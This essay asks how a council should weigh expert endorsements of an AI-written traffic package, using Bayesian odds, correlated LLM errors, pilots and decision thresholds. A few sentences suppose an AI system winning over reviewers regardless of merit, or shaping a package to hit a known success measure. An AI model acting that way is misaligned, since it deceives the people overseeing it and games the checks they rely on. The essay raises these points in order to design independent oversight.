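Most of the councillors who vote on the congestion package can't rerun a traffic model, so even after a careful blind review they will want to know what transport experts think. Suppose the council asks ten experts, and eight endorse the package. One councillor distrusts anything a machine wrote, and another has no strong feelings about machines. How much should the eight endorsements change each councillor's view of the package?

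### Why a councillor can't always think for herself

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that someone can rationally believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that somebody else has that evidence. She may lack the training to gather it, or even to understand it. Because he struggled with first-year calculus, Hardwig thinks he might never be able to check relativity theory, but he believes it anyway. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person can master so little of it.

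Kant advised people to think for themselves. Hardwig replies that anyone who did so on every subject would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A layperson who asks a second expert about the first is still not independent, since she then relies on the second. Hardwig concludes that a layperson can't rationally refuse to defer to someone she accepts as an expert.

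That is too strong for a council. Two of the ten experts refused to endorse the package, so a councillor who accepts all ten as experts can't defer to all of them. But the argument still gives a distrustful councillor some reason to reconsider. She can deny that the AI system is an expert, but transport engineers endorse its package, and she presumably trusts them about bridges.

Hardwig also claims that the fact that an expert has good reasons for a claim isn't itself evidence for a layperson, because hearing about the expert doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this, I think rightly. If engineers endorse good plans more often than bad ones, their endorsement is evidence for anyone who can't examine the plan. Hardwig's point does hold for a reader who has fully examined the plan, because the engineers' opinion then gives her no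 further evidence.

### Which experts to trust

The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a non-expert can use to judge between experts who disagree: their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

Arguments help even a listener who can't fully follow them. If one engineer answers every objection and her rival leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that she knows more. Speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because people can train for them. They are nearly worthless as signs of what a language model knows, because it can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, correct or not.

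Track records are probably the best of the five. A non-expert may be unable to judge an expert's answer when it is given, but can often check it later. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. Similarly, forecasting that a package will remove 4,500 vehicles takes an engineer, but anyone with a counter can check the forecast in two years. The council should therefore ask both the experts and the AI system for old forecasts whose dates have passed.

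Bentham says the weight of an authority depends on four conditions. The person must know enough about the subject and be honest. His opinion must be about the question at hand or something close to it, and it must reach the listener accurately. The last two are easy to overlook. An engineer who endorsed road charges in general hasn't endorsed this one, and a cautious four-page letter may be shortened to "experts back the plan" in a press release.

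Bentham ranks professional opinion highest because a person who earns a living by being right has both the means and the motive to find out what is true. He ranks power, wealth and general reputation lower because they provide the means without the motive. An AI system has a great deal of information but no livelihood to lose. The company that sells it does, but this helps only if the company loses money when the system's forecasts are wrong.

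Bentham accepts citing experts on subjects such as medicine or astronomy, which most listeners can't judge for themselves. Citing an expert becomes a fallacy when listeners could follow the arguments and someone offers them a name instead. So it is reasonable to cite engineers on the traffic model, but a councillor who answers a complaint about parking prices with "eight experts support this" is dodging the complaint.

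### Priors, odds and ten experts

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Here, the package is *sound* if the main claim of its supporting report is true for both traffic and low-income households. The distrustful councillor's prior that the package is sound is 20%, and the trusting councillor's is 50%.

The calculation is easier with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and 50% gives odds of 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

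Suppose that an expert endorses a sound package 70% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and a refusal has one of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If the ten experts judge independently, the ratios multiply:

1.75⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 22

The distrustful councillor's odds rise from 0.25 to 5.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 5.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 85%. The trusting councillor's odds rise from 1 to 22, a probability of about 96%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 11, although neither has changed her mind about machines.

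Other votes would have moved them differently:

| Experts who endorse | Likelihood ratio | Councillor who starts at 20% | Councillor who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 269 | 99% | over 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 22 | 85% | 96% |
| 6 of 10 | 1.8 | 31% | 64% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 11% | 34% |

An even split among these experts counts against the package. They endorse 40% of unsound packages and 70% of sound ones, so 50% support is closer to what we would expect for an unsound package.

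The result depends heavily on the 70% and the 40%, which I made up. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are open to roughly the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's. If he is right about transport experts, the two percentages should be much closer together. With 70% and 60%, eight endorsements out of ten have a combined ratio of only 1.9, and the councillors reach 33% and 66%. A council can roughly estimate the right figures by checking how the same experts judged earlier packages whose results are now known.

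Likelihood ratios also help in weighing the opinions of experts who have something to gain. Bentham gives these opinions a weight below zero, so that an expert's support for a claim becomes a reason to believe the opposite, which would require a ratio below 1. But if a camera company endorses every plan with cameras in it, sound or unsound, the ratio is exactly 1, and the council should ignore its endorsement. The ratio drops below 1 only if the company prefers unsound plans, perhaps because a charge that fails to deter drivers brings in more money.

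Bentham is more convincing on the reverse case, where an opinion goes against the speaker's interest. A car-park operator who would lose customers under the package might endorse 20% of sound packages and 5% of unsound ones. He would then be four times as likely to endorse a sound package as an unsound one, a ratio higher than the combined ratio of two of the ordinary experts.

### A prior of zero

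A councillor who would think the package unsound whatever anyone found out, because a machine wrote it, has in effect a prior of zero that it is sound. Her odds are 0, and 0 × 22 is still 0, so neither a unanimous panel nor a successful trial in the city's own streets would change her mind. Statisticians call the advice against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

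A package would deserve a zero chance of working if it contradicted itself, for example by promising both to cut traffic by 10% and to leave every vehicle count unchanged, because no evidence could make it work. But a machine can write a sound package without any contradiction. It could, by copying or by luck, produce word for word the package that a good transport planner would have written, and a reader can't give one of them a chance of working and the other none.

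Evidence can, however, move a very low prior. Someone who at first gives a package a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound will raise that to about 2% if eight of ten experts endorse it, and to 21% if all ten do. Her prior is justified if she has grounds to think that 999 of every 1,000 similar packages are unsound, which would take a remarkable record of failure.

Some people who seem to have a prior of zero probably have a different objection. They may doubt the evidence, because they think a clever enough system could win over any panel, whether or not the package is sound. The panel's agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the council could respond by looking for evidence that the system had no chance to influence. Others object to machines drafting laws at all, however well the laws work. Agreement among engineers can't answer that objection, because it isn't about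 whether the package is sound. Asking what result would change their minds is a good way to tell the two groups apart.

### Setting a prior from the system's record

Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, calls guesses based on the speaker "a reasonable way to construct a prior", which data must then update. He points out that a doctor is more likely than an accountant to give good medical advice, although either may be wrong. So the distrustful councillor may base her prior on the fact that a machine wrote the package, but she needs a figure she can defend.

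Suppose the system has written ten earlier traffic packages whose results are in, and three met their targets. That suggests a prior of 30%. Because ten cases is a small sample, she could use an old correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 4 out of 12, or 33%. The correction also keeps the prior above zero for a system that had failed all ten times, which would get 1 out of 12, or 8%.

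The earlier packages have to resemble this one, because results from an older version of the system or from rural bus timetables are weak evidence about how it will perform. She should also look up how often packages written by people met their targets. If consultants' packages did so 35% of the time, a prior of 33% is a reason to be wary of traffic packages in general, and only slightly more wary of those a machine wrote.

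Once she has set her prior, she must not count the same distrust again. Suppose the system's poor record lowered her probability from 50% to 20%, dividing her odds by four. The eight endorsements should then raise it to 85%. If she divides her odds by four again because "it's still a machine's plan", she reaches only 58%. This mistake is easy to make over several weeks of meetings, because the thought that a machine wrote the package feels new each time it comes up.

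Distrust of machines can also legitimately reduce the weight given to expert endorsements. Experts may find it harder to spot flaws in smooth machine-written prose. Suppose they therefore endorse 55% of unsound machine-written packages instead of 40%. Each endorsement is then weaker evidence that a package is sound. The combined ratio for eight endorsements out of ten falls from 22 to about 3.1, and the two councillors' probabilities that the package is sound become 43% and 75%. The system's record of producing sound packages belongs in the prior, and the experts' ability to recognise one belongs in the likelihood ratio. Keeping these separate lets a councillor account for both worries without counting either twice.

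### When ten endorsements are worth two

The ratio of 22 is also valid only if the ten experts judged independently. Suppose that all ten read only a short summary by the transport department and never opened the supporting report. If the summary left out a flaw, all ten missed it. The council might then treat the whole panel as two independent endorsements, with a ratio of 1.75², or about 3.1. The distrustful councillor ends up at 43% and the trusting one at 75%.

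Even this calculation is generous, because it omits the two refusals. If the council instead scales the whole vote down to a fifth, it has 1.6 endorsements and 0.4 of a refusal. The ratio is then about 1.9, and the councillors reach 32% and 65%.

Bentham denies that the number of people who hold an opinion adds to its force, unless each of them had the means and the motive to get it right. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Once someone has counted the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when she is right than when she is wrong.

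In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. In practice, an engineer who copies his colleagues' opinions adds something only if he is careful about whom he copies, because that choice is itself a judgement. This is a reason to ask the panel members how they came to agree, instead of assuming that their agreement counts as ten opinions or as one.

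With a machine-generated package, independence can also fail in ways the council may not think of. The model learned partly from what transport experts have published, so they may like its package because it repeats their own views. If the profession overestimates how many drivers switch to buses, the model has probably learned the same mistake and the reviewers won't notice it. A human consultant who went to the same universities has the same problem, perhaps to a lesser degree. The experts may also have used AI systems to review the package, and those systems may share its errors.

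### How much do AI systems share their mistakes?

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

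*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern on legal questions, which are closer to a council's work. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

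Researchers often summarise such results as an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more such models could not raise that number above about 2.6. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel's was right 72% of the time. When all nine models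 agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the 0.02% predicted for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made them share slightly more errors.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested both newer and small systems on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. They give the example of an eight-to-two vote in which three of the eight share a blind spot, which is much like the council's problem.

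| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 5 models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to a council in 2026, because its experts are likely to use systems like these. Three products from three competing companies provided less independent information than two independent judges would. Using models from different companies doesn't add much independence. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). In Kohli's panel, the two models that shared the most errors were one from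 Anthropic and one from Google. *SynthAVE* did find a clear gap, with 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but even 0.34 is far from independence.

The leading models can still be good judges. The three in the last row were right 93% of the time by majority vote, whereas the ten small judges were right about 60% of the time, counting ties as errors. An effective number measures how much independent information a panel contains, and a panel with little of it can still be accurate. The studies differ on whether a panel outperforms its best member. Kohli found that the best single model did about as well as the panel or better, but the *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members. A council usually wouldn't know in advance which model was best, which is a reason to ask several.

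The tasks were also far from policy work. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings. Counting these as errors would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same material, roughly twice the figure for the models. If ten transport experts are worth five independent ones, their eight-to-two vote has a ratio of about 4.7, and the councillors reach 54% and 82%. I think 4.7 is a more realistic starting point than 22, but it is rough. The annotators weren't transport experts, Kohli's estimate treats them as interchangeable, and Hossain and colleagues warn that an effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

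### When a model marks its own work

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model judges another's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some significantly overrated models from their own company. This happens because the judge compares each answer with its own, so when both models make the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Shared errors could therefore produce some of what researchers call self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, without any preference for a familiar style.

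The opposite error also matters. A model acting as a judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. If an expert checks the city's package with an older chatbot, the chatbot may flag as mistakes the parts that are better than its own answers would be.

An expert who uses a chatbot to find a clause or check a sum is still judging the package herself. But if three experts paste the whole package into similar systems and pass on the verdicts, the council should count them as roughly one reviewer. If the same system also wrote the package, the council should count them as less than one, because the review will tend to miss the mistakes that the system makes.

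### Do people weigh sources sensibly?

Councillors won't multiply likelihood ratios, so it matters whether their unaided judgement comes close to the Bayesian answer. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, studied arguments that condemn something because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, such an argument has some force if the things Hitler favoured were mostly bad, and none if he favoured good and bad things equally often. In three experiments, people's ratings of the argument responded to the probabilities that the theory treats as relevant. The researchers also calculated how convincing the argument ought to be from the probabilities participants had stated, and the results supported the theory without any parameters being adjusted to improve the fit.

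*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports a similar experiment on attacks against a speaker. People were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant to the truth of the speaker's claim, and the researchers doubt that anyone could suppress this sensitivity in a courtroom.

These findings are encouraging, but they mostly concern whether people reason consistently from what they already believe. Someone who dismisses the package because she is convinced that machines write only nonsense is reasoning consistently from a mistaken belief. People can also give a source far more weight than they realise when their own side is involved, as the students in Cohen's experiment did when they judged a welfare policy almost entirely by which party supported it.

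The theory behind this research covers more than a speaker's record. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments leave out the source's reliability, while a Bayesian approach can include it. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), citing Bovens and Hartmann (2003), add that our belief in what we are told depends partly on how well it fits with everything else we know. That fit can also lower or raise our trust in the source. If the AI system forecast a 45% cut in traffic where similar schemes had achieved 10 to 20%, a councillor should doubt the forecast and also lower her opinion of the system. If three sources that had never seen each other's work all forecast a cut of about 11%, she should think better of all three, since unreliable sources would be unlikely to agree on the figure by chance.

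### What to ask the panel

A vote of eight to two is a poor summary of what ten experts know. Before relying on it, the council should ask each of them, in writing and separately:

- What are your reasons, and which parts of the package did you check yourself?
- What did you read, whom did you talk to, and did you use an AI system?
- Who pays you, and would you gain or lose if the council adopted the package?
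- Did you reach your judgement before or after you learned that a machine wrote it?

The wording of the main question also matters. Penn State's *Expert Judgments* recommends separating technical judgements from value judgements, breaking complex questions into simpler ones, and recording how each expert thinks the system in question works. "Is this a good package?" doesn't follow the first two recommendations. An engineer might answer no because she dislikes charging drivers, and on that her vote should count no more than anyone else's. Her expertise does apply to "How likely is the package to remove at least 4,000 vehicles from the peak?" She can also answer that question with a probability, whereas a yes-or-no vote would record 55% and 95% as the same endorsement.

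The question about the label guards against counting distrust twice. This could happen if an expert marked the package down because a machine wrote it, and a councillor then started from 20% for the same reason. Judgements that the experts made blind don't have this problem, so the council should use those in the calculation.

The council should spend most of its time on the two experts who refused. Their reasons may be weak, or may concern values. But if one of them says the traffic model uses bus times from before the main bridge closed, someone can check that in an afternoon. If she is right and the other nine hadn't noticed, the eight endorsements are worth very little until an engineer reruns the model with the correct times.

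## Weighing evidence of outcomes

If all ten experts on the council's panel relied on one summary from the transport department, their eight endorsements leave the distrustful councillor at 43% and the trusting one at 75%. Asking ten more experts to read the same summary would hardly change those figures. The council could instead try the package in part of the city and count the cars there.

Measured results address distrust of a proposal's author better than an expert's endorsement does. An expert forms her opinion by reading what the proposer wrote, so a false or missing figure can distort her opinion. Drivers who switch to the bus because of a road charge haven't read the supporting report, so a traffic count doesn't depend on the honesty of the AI system that wrote the report or of the officials who instructed it.

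Evidence of outcomes is reliable only if someone independent of the proposal chooses the measure of success and collects the data. If the transport department chooses the measure, it could count cars on one bridge while drivers use the next one, and a system that knew the measure in advance could design a package to meet it. The council should therefore have its auditor or a university set the measure, place the counters and publish the figures.

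### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have long disputed whether to trust mechanical methods, and much of the argument has rested on outcomes. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the dispute to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

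In a 1941 study of 343 schizophrenia patients who received electroshock therapy, the gap was much larger. The published figures imply that a 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of the patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. By 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject, there were about 20 such comparisons. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie. In the rest, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians.

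A later review covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Formulas clearly won in 64, clinicians clearly won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies clinicians won had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where people should prefer clinicians. The abstract of *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

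Grove and Meehl complain that most professionals kept using their own judgement anyway. They are hardly neutral, since Meehl's book had started much of the argument, and they count ties as wins for the formulas because formulas are cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. Still, when a psychiatrist said in 1928 that no adding-up of facts could match his experience, anyone could check his claim against the parole records, which contradicted it.

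The analogy with the city's package is loose. Burgess had thousands of cases with known results, while the city has one package and perhaps ten earlier ones to compare it with. Anyone could also follow his method, which required only counting to 21. Grove and Meehl call a method mechanical only if its predictions are precisely reproducible, but a chatbot asked twice for a traffic plan will usually write two different plans. In that respect it is more like the psychiatrists than the formula. A policy package also recommends what to do, while a parole prediction leaves the board to decide who goes free.

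The same method of comparison can still be used for policy proposals. Before a pilot starts, the AI system, the department's own planners and an outside consultant could each give the auditor a sealed forecast of the result. This takes almost no effort, and after a few pilots the council would have a record of how accurate each forecaster was on the same cases.

### What a council can find out before it adopts

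Some evidence of outcomes is much stronger than other evidence. In rough order, with the weakest at the top:

| Kind of evidence | In the city | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An independent engineer runs the package through a traffic model | Whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones |
| Similar measures elsewhere | Traffic counts from cities that already charge drivers | Whether this city is like those, and which cities nobody mentioned |
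| Pilot | All four measures for six months on the roads into the centre from the east | What would have happened without them |
| Randomised trial | A lottery decides which of 2,000 volunteer drivers pay the charge | What happens when everybody pays it |
| Staged roll-out | The measures reach one district after another, in an order drawn by lot, with a vote before each stage | Harms that take years to appear |

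Simulation comes last mainly because the proposer may already have used it. If the AI system tried thousands of packages in a traffic model and kept the one that scored best, that package will score well in the model whether or not it works on real streets. A second model that the system had not used would be a better test.

A randomised trial is the best way to find out what caused a change, because chance alone decides who pays the charge. But if only 1,000 drivers pay, the roads stay as crowded as before. When everybody pays, traffic falls, and some people who had given up driving may come back. The trial would not show these effects, and a staged roll-out would show them only after the city had bought most of the cameras.

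The order isn't strict. Careful counts from eight similar cities would be worth more than a pilot that ran over the summer holidays.

### What a pilot does to two councillors

Suppose the city runs the six-month pilot. The auditor will call it a success if traffic into the centre from the east falls by at least 10% compared with traffic from other directions, after allowing for drivers who change route, and if a survey finds that low-income households in the east are no worse off on average. Suppose also that the pilot would succeed 80% of the time if the package is sound and 20% if it isn't. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

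| | Before the pilot | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful councillor | 43% | 75% | 16% |
| Trusting councillor | 75% | 92% | 43% |

A successful pilot makes the distrustful councillor as confident as the trusting one was at the start. It moves her slightly more than the panel of ten did, because its ratio is slightly higher than the panel vote's ratio of about 3.1.

The 20% chance that an unsound package succeeds deserves the most attention, because it depends on how well the auditor designs the pilot. If the pilot only compared traffic before and after, and a recession began in the second month, an unsound package might succeed 60% of the time. The ratio would be only 1.3, and a success would raise the councillors' estimates to 51% and 80%. A second pilot on the same roads with the same counters would add less evidence than the first, because it could repeat the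 same mistake.

### How sure a council needs to be

A probability of 75% doesn't tell the council how to vote. That also depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that the package is sound, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. On average, adopting it is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose a sound package would bring the city $30 million in saved time and other benefits, and an unsound one would cost it $20 million before the council noticed and switched it off. A yes vote is then justified if the chance that the package is sound is above 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Both councillors put the chance higher than that before the pilot, so on these figures even the distrustful one should vote yes, although she thinks the package will probably fail.

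If the city can't easily switch it off, because the cameras come with a ten-year contract and the bus lanes require rebuilding three junctions, the loss rises to $70 million and the threshold to 70 ÷ 100, or 70%. The distrustful councillor should then vote no with her estimate at 43%, but yes if a successful pilot raises it to 75%.

The same figures show how much a pilot is worth, leaving aside its cost and the delay:

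| | Distrustful councillor (43%) | Trusting councillor (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $20 million: adopting now | +$1.7 million | +$17.7 million |
| Loss of $20 million: value added by a pilot | $6.5 million | Nothing |
| Loss of $70 million: adopting now | −$26.6 million | +$5.4 million |
| Loss of $70 million: value added by a pilot | $2.5 million | $9.3 million |

When the package is easy to undo, the pilot is worth nothing to the trusting councillor because it can't change her vote. Even a failed pilot would leave her confidence at 43%, above the threshold for voting yes. When the package is hard to undo, she should want the pilot more than anyone else, since without it she would vote yes and risk losing $70 million.

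How easily a package can be reversed can matter more than who wrote it. Because a machine wrote this one, the distrustful councillor started from a 20% chance that it was sound instead of 50%, and after a successful pilot her estimate is still 17 points lower as a result. The camera contract and the junctions raise the threshold for approval by 30 points. A consultancy's package with a 65% chance of being sound should be rejected if a mistake would cost $70 million, while a machine's package with a 43% chance should pass if a mistake would cost $20 million. A councillor who fears machine-written policy would therefore often do better to amend the package than to reject it. She could ask the city to rent the cameras, paint the bus lanes before rebuilding anything, and let the charge expire after two years unless the council votes to renew it.

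That last condition is important because a measure that looks easy to undo can be hard to undo in practice. For example, once a road charge funds the evening buses, a council that abolishes the charge has to find the money elsewhere.

The rule is crude. It combines time saved by commuters and hardship for poor households in one sum, which hides a disagreement that councillors ought to have openly. It treats an unsound package as a single outcome, although a cut of 9% is much better than none. It also compares the package only with doing nothing, when a better package may be available.

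### Policies that machines have designed

Researchers have been testing machine-designed policies for several years, mostly on simulated people. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated a small economy whose four or ten inhabitants gathered and traded wood and stone, and built houses for money. The inhabitants were programs that learned by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, to do well for themselves. Another program, the planner, used the same method to learn to set income tax rates that made the whole group better off.

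The researchers compared the planner with economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, the best-known method for calculating optimal tax rates. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the two produced almost the same rates. In the economy of wood and houses with four inhabitants, the planner scored 8% higher than the formula on a measure of average wellbeing that gives the poor more weight, and 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten inhabitants, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The first version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in the balance between equality and productivity.

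The planner's tax schedule was odd, with the highest rates on middle incomes and the lowest on the brackets just above and below them. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation for schedules like this. A reviewer who relied on arguments would have had none to assess, but she could still have looked at how the inhabitants fared.

These inhabitants could do only a few things, whereas real taxpayers can move away, retire early or hire an accountant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's win depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on nobody responding in ways the model leaves out. For example, Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal tax when welfare meant average wellbeing, but often lost to it when welfare meant equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready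 for use as real policy.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a machine's rule on people playing for money. In each round of their online game, four players received coins, and in most groups one player received more than the others. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a "referee" then divided the fund among them. After ten rounds under each of two referees, the players voted for the one they wanted in the final rounds.

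The researchers collected about 4,000 records of people playing and trained programs to imitate how they played and voted. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. The rule it found paid players according to the share of their own coins they had put in, and paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

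Real players then chose between that rule and several others:

| Rival rule | Votes for the machine's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back what she put in, plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of own coins, with no penalty for giving little | 54.5% |
| People who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote | 63.3% |
| A rule that the same kind of system designed for perfectly rational players | 57.2% |

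The players saw only "referee A" and "referee B", so an AI label can't have affected the votes. The machine's advantage disappeared in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4% of the vote against the third rule in the table, too close to even to show which one players preferred.

The last row is the most useful one for a council. A machine designed both rules in that contest, and the only difference was the simulated people it was trained on. The rule designed for rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the richest. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. A package that works well on simulated drivers can likewise fail if those drivers are too simple, so a council should ask what data they were based on.

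Newer systems use language models both to design the policy and to simulate the citizens. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model played 100 American workers, each with a short biography, and also the planner who set their taxes. The planner's tax schedule raised the simulated workers' welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. A schedule tuned in the spirit of Saez's formula did better, with a gain of 114%, although the abstract says that the planner improves on Saez's approach. The researchers started that tuning from the planner's own solution, which gave it some help. The 93% gain means little outside the simulation, because the score included the workers' satisfaction with their taxes, which the language model determined.

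When the planner in that study changed the rates every 8 steps, before the workers had finished adjusting, it reached only 62% of the best possible welfare. It reached 90% with 128 steps between changes. A city piloting a road charge could make the same mistake if it judged the results after three weeks, because people need time to find another route or change their shifts.

*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to plan taxes, and reports more equality with little loss of output, again in simulation. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tries to infer hidden traits of the simulated people it sets incentives for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Can Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour* (2025), some of the Democratic AI researchers return to human players and train a planner that gets people to keep contributing to a shared resource.

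Language models may simulate citizens more believably than earlier programs did, but the simulated citizens may still choose differently from real people. *General Social Agents* (2025) compared people's choices in a set of money-sharing games with those of an AI model with no special preparation. In most games, people split fairly evenly between the two options, but the model strongly favoured one option in nearly every game. Its average error was about 26 percentage points. In the invented city, an error half that size in the share of drivers who switch to the bus could turn a successful package into a failed one.

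All these tests differ greatly from life in a real city. The simulations had at most 100 citizens, and the players in the online game earned up to £8 for half an hour's work. Nobody lost a job because of a bad rule, had to explain it to a neighbour, or could vote out the people who chose it. The results show that a machine can design a rule that people prefer to one designed by people, at least in a small game. But they provide very little evidence about whether this package will remove 4,500 vehicles.

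### Why good results can mislead

Good results deserve some suspicion, whoever proposed the policy. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter to get more people to sign up for something. They compared 126 randomised trials by two of the largest US government teams that test nudges, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

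DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the published effects and the government teams' results, which were a sixth as large, to selective publication, which small samples made worse. They attribute most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge, so the gap is weak evidence that effects shrink when a government applies them on a large scale. Journals had mostly printed the trials that came out well, so the published figure of 8.7 points was too high to begin with. A drafter who shows a council the best three studies out of ten misleads it in the same way, and an honest drafter who relies on published studies can do so without knowing. When the city's report cites road charges that worked elsewhere, the council should ask for a list of all the cities that tried one. It could also ask people who run such schemes what to expect. DellaVigna and Linos found that most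 forecasters overestimated the government teams' results, but that people who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

Some effects shrink at scale. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) cites research showing that pilots run by charities often have larger but less certain effects, and that scaled-up versions often do worse. The city's department would probably put its best staff on the pilot and answer every complaint within a day, which it couldn't do everywhere. If the pilot cuts traffic by 12% and the full scheme is a fifth less effective, the full scheme cuts traffic by 9.6% and the city misses its target. The auditor could raise the pass mark to 12.5% to allow for this, but then more packages that are sound would fail.

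Pilots also miss slow harms. Six months is long enough to count cars, but not to see whether rents rise along the faster bus routes, shops in the centre close, or cleaners who start work at five in the morning move to jobs elsewhere. The survey of low-income households would look fine in the sixth month but might not in the fourth year. A pilot can also miss slow benefits, such as people buying fewer second cars. So the council should keep the counters and the survey running after it adopts the package, and decide in advance which results would lead it to reconsider.

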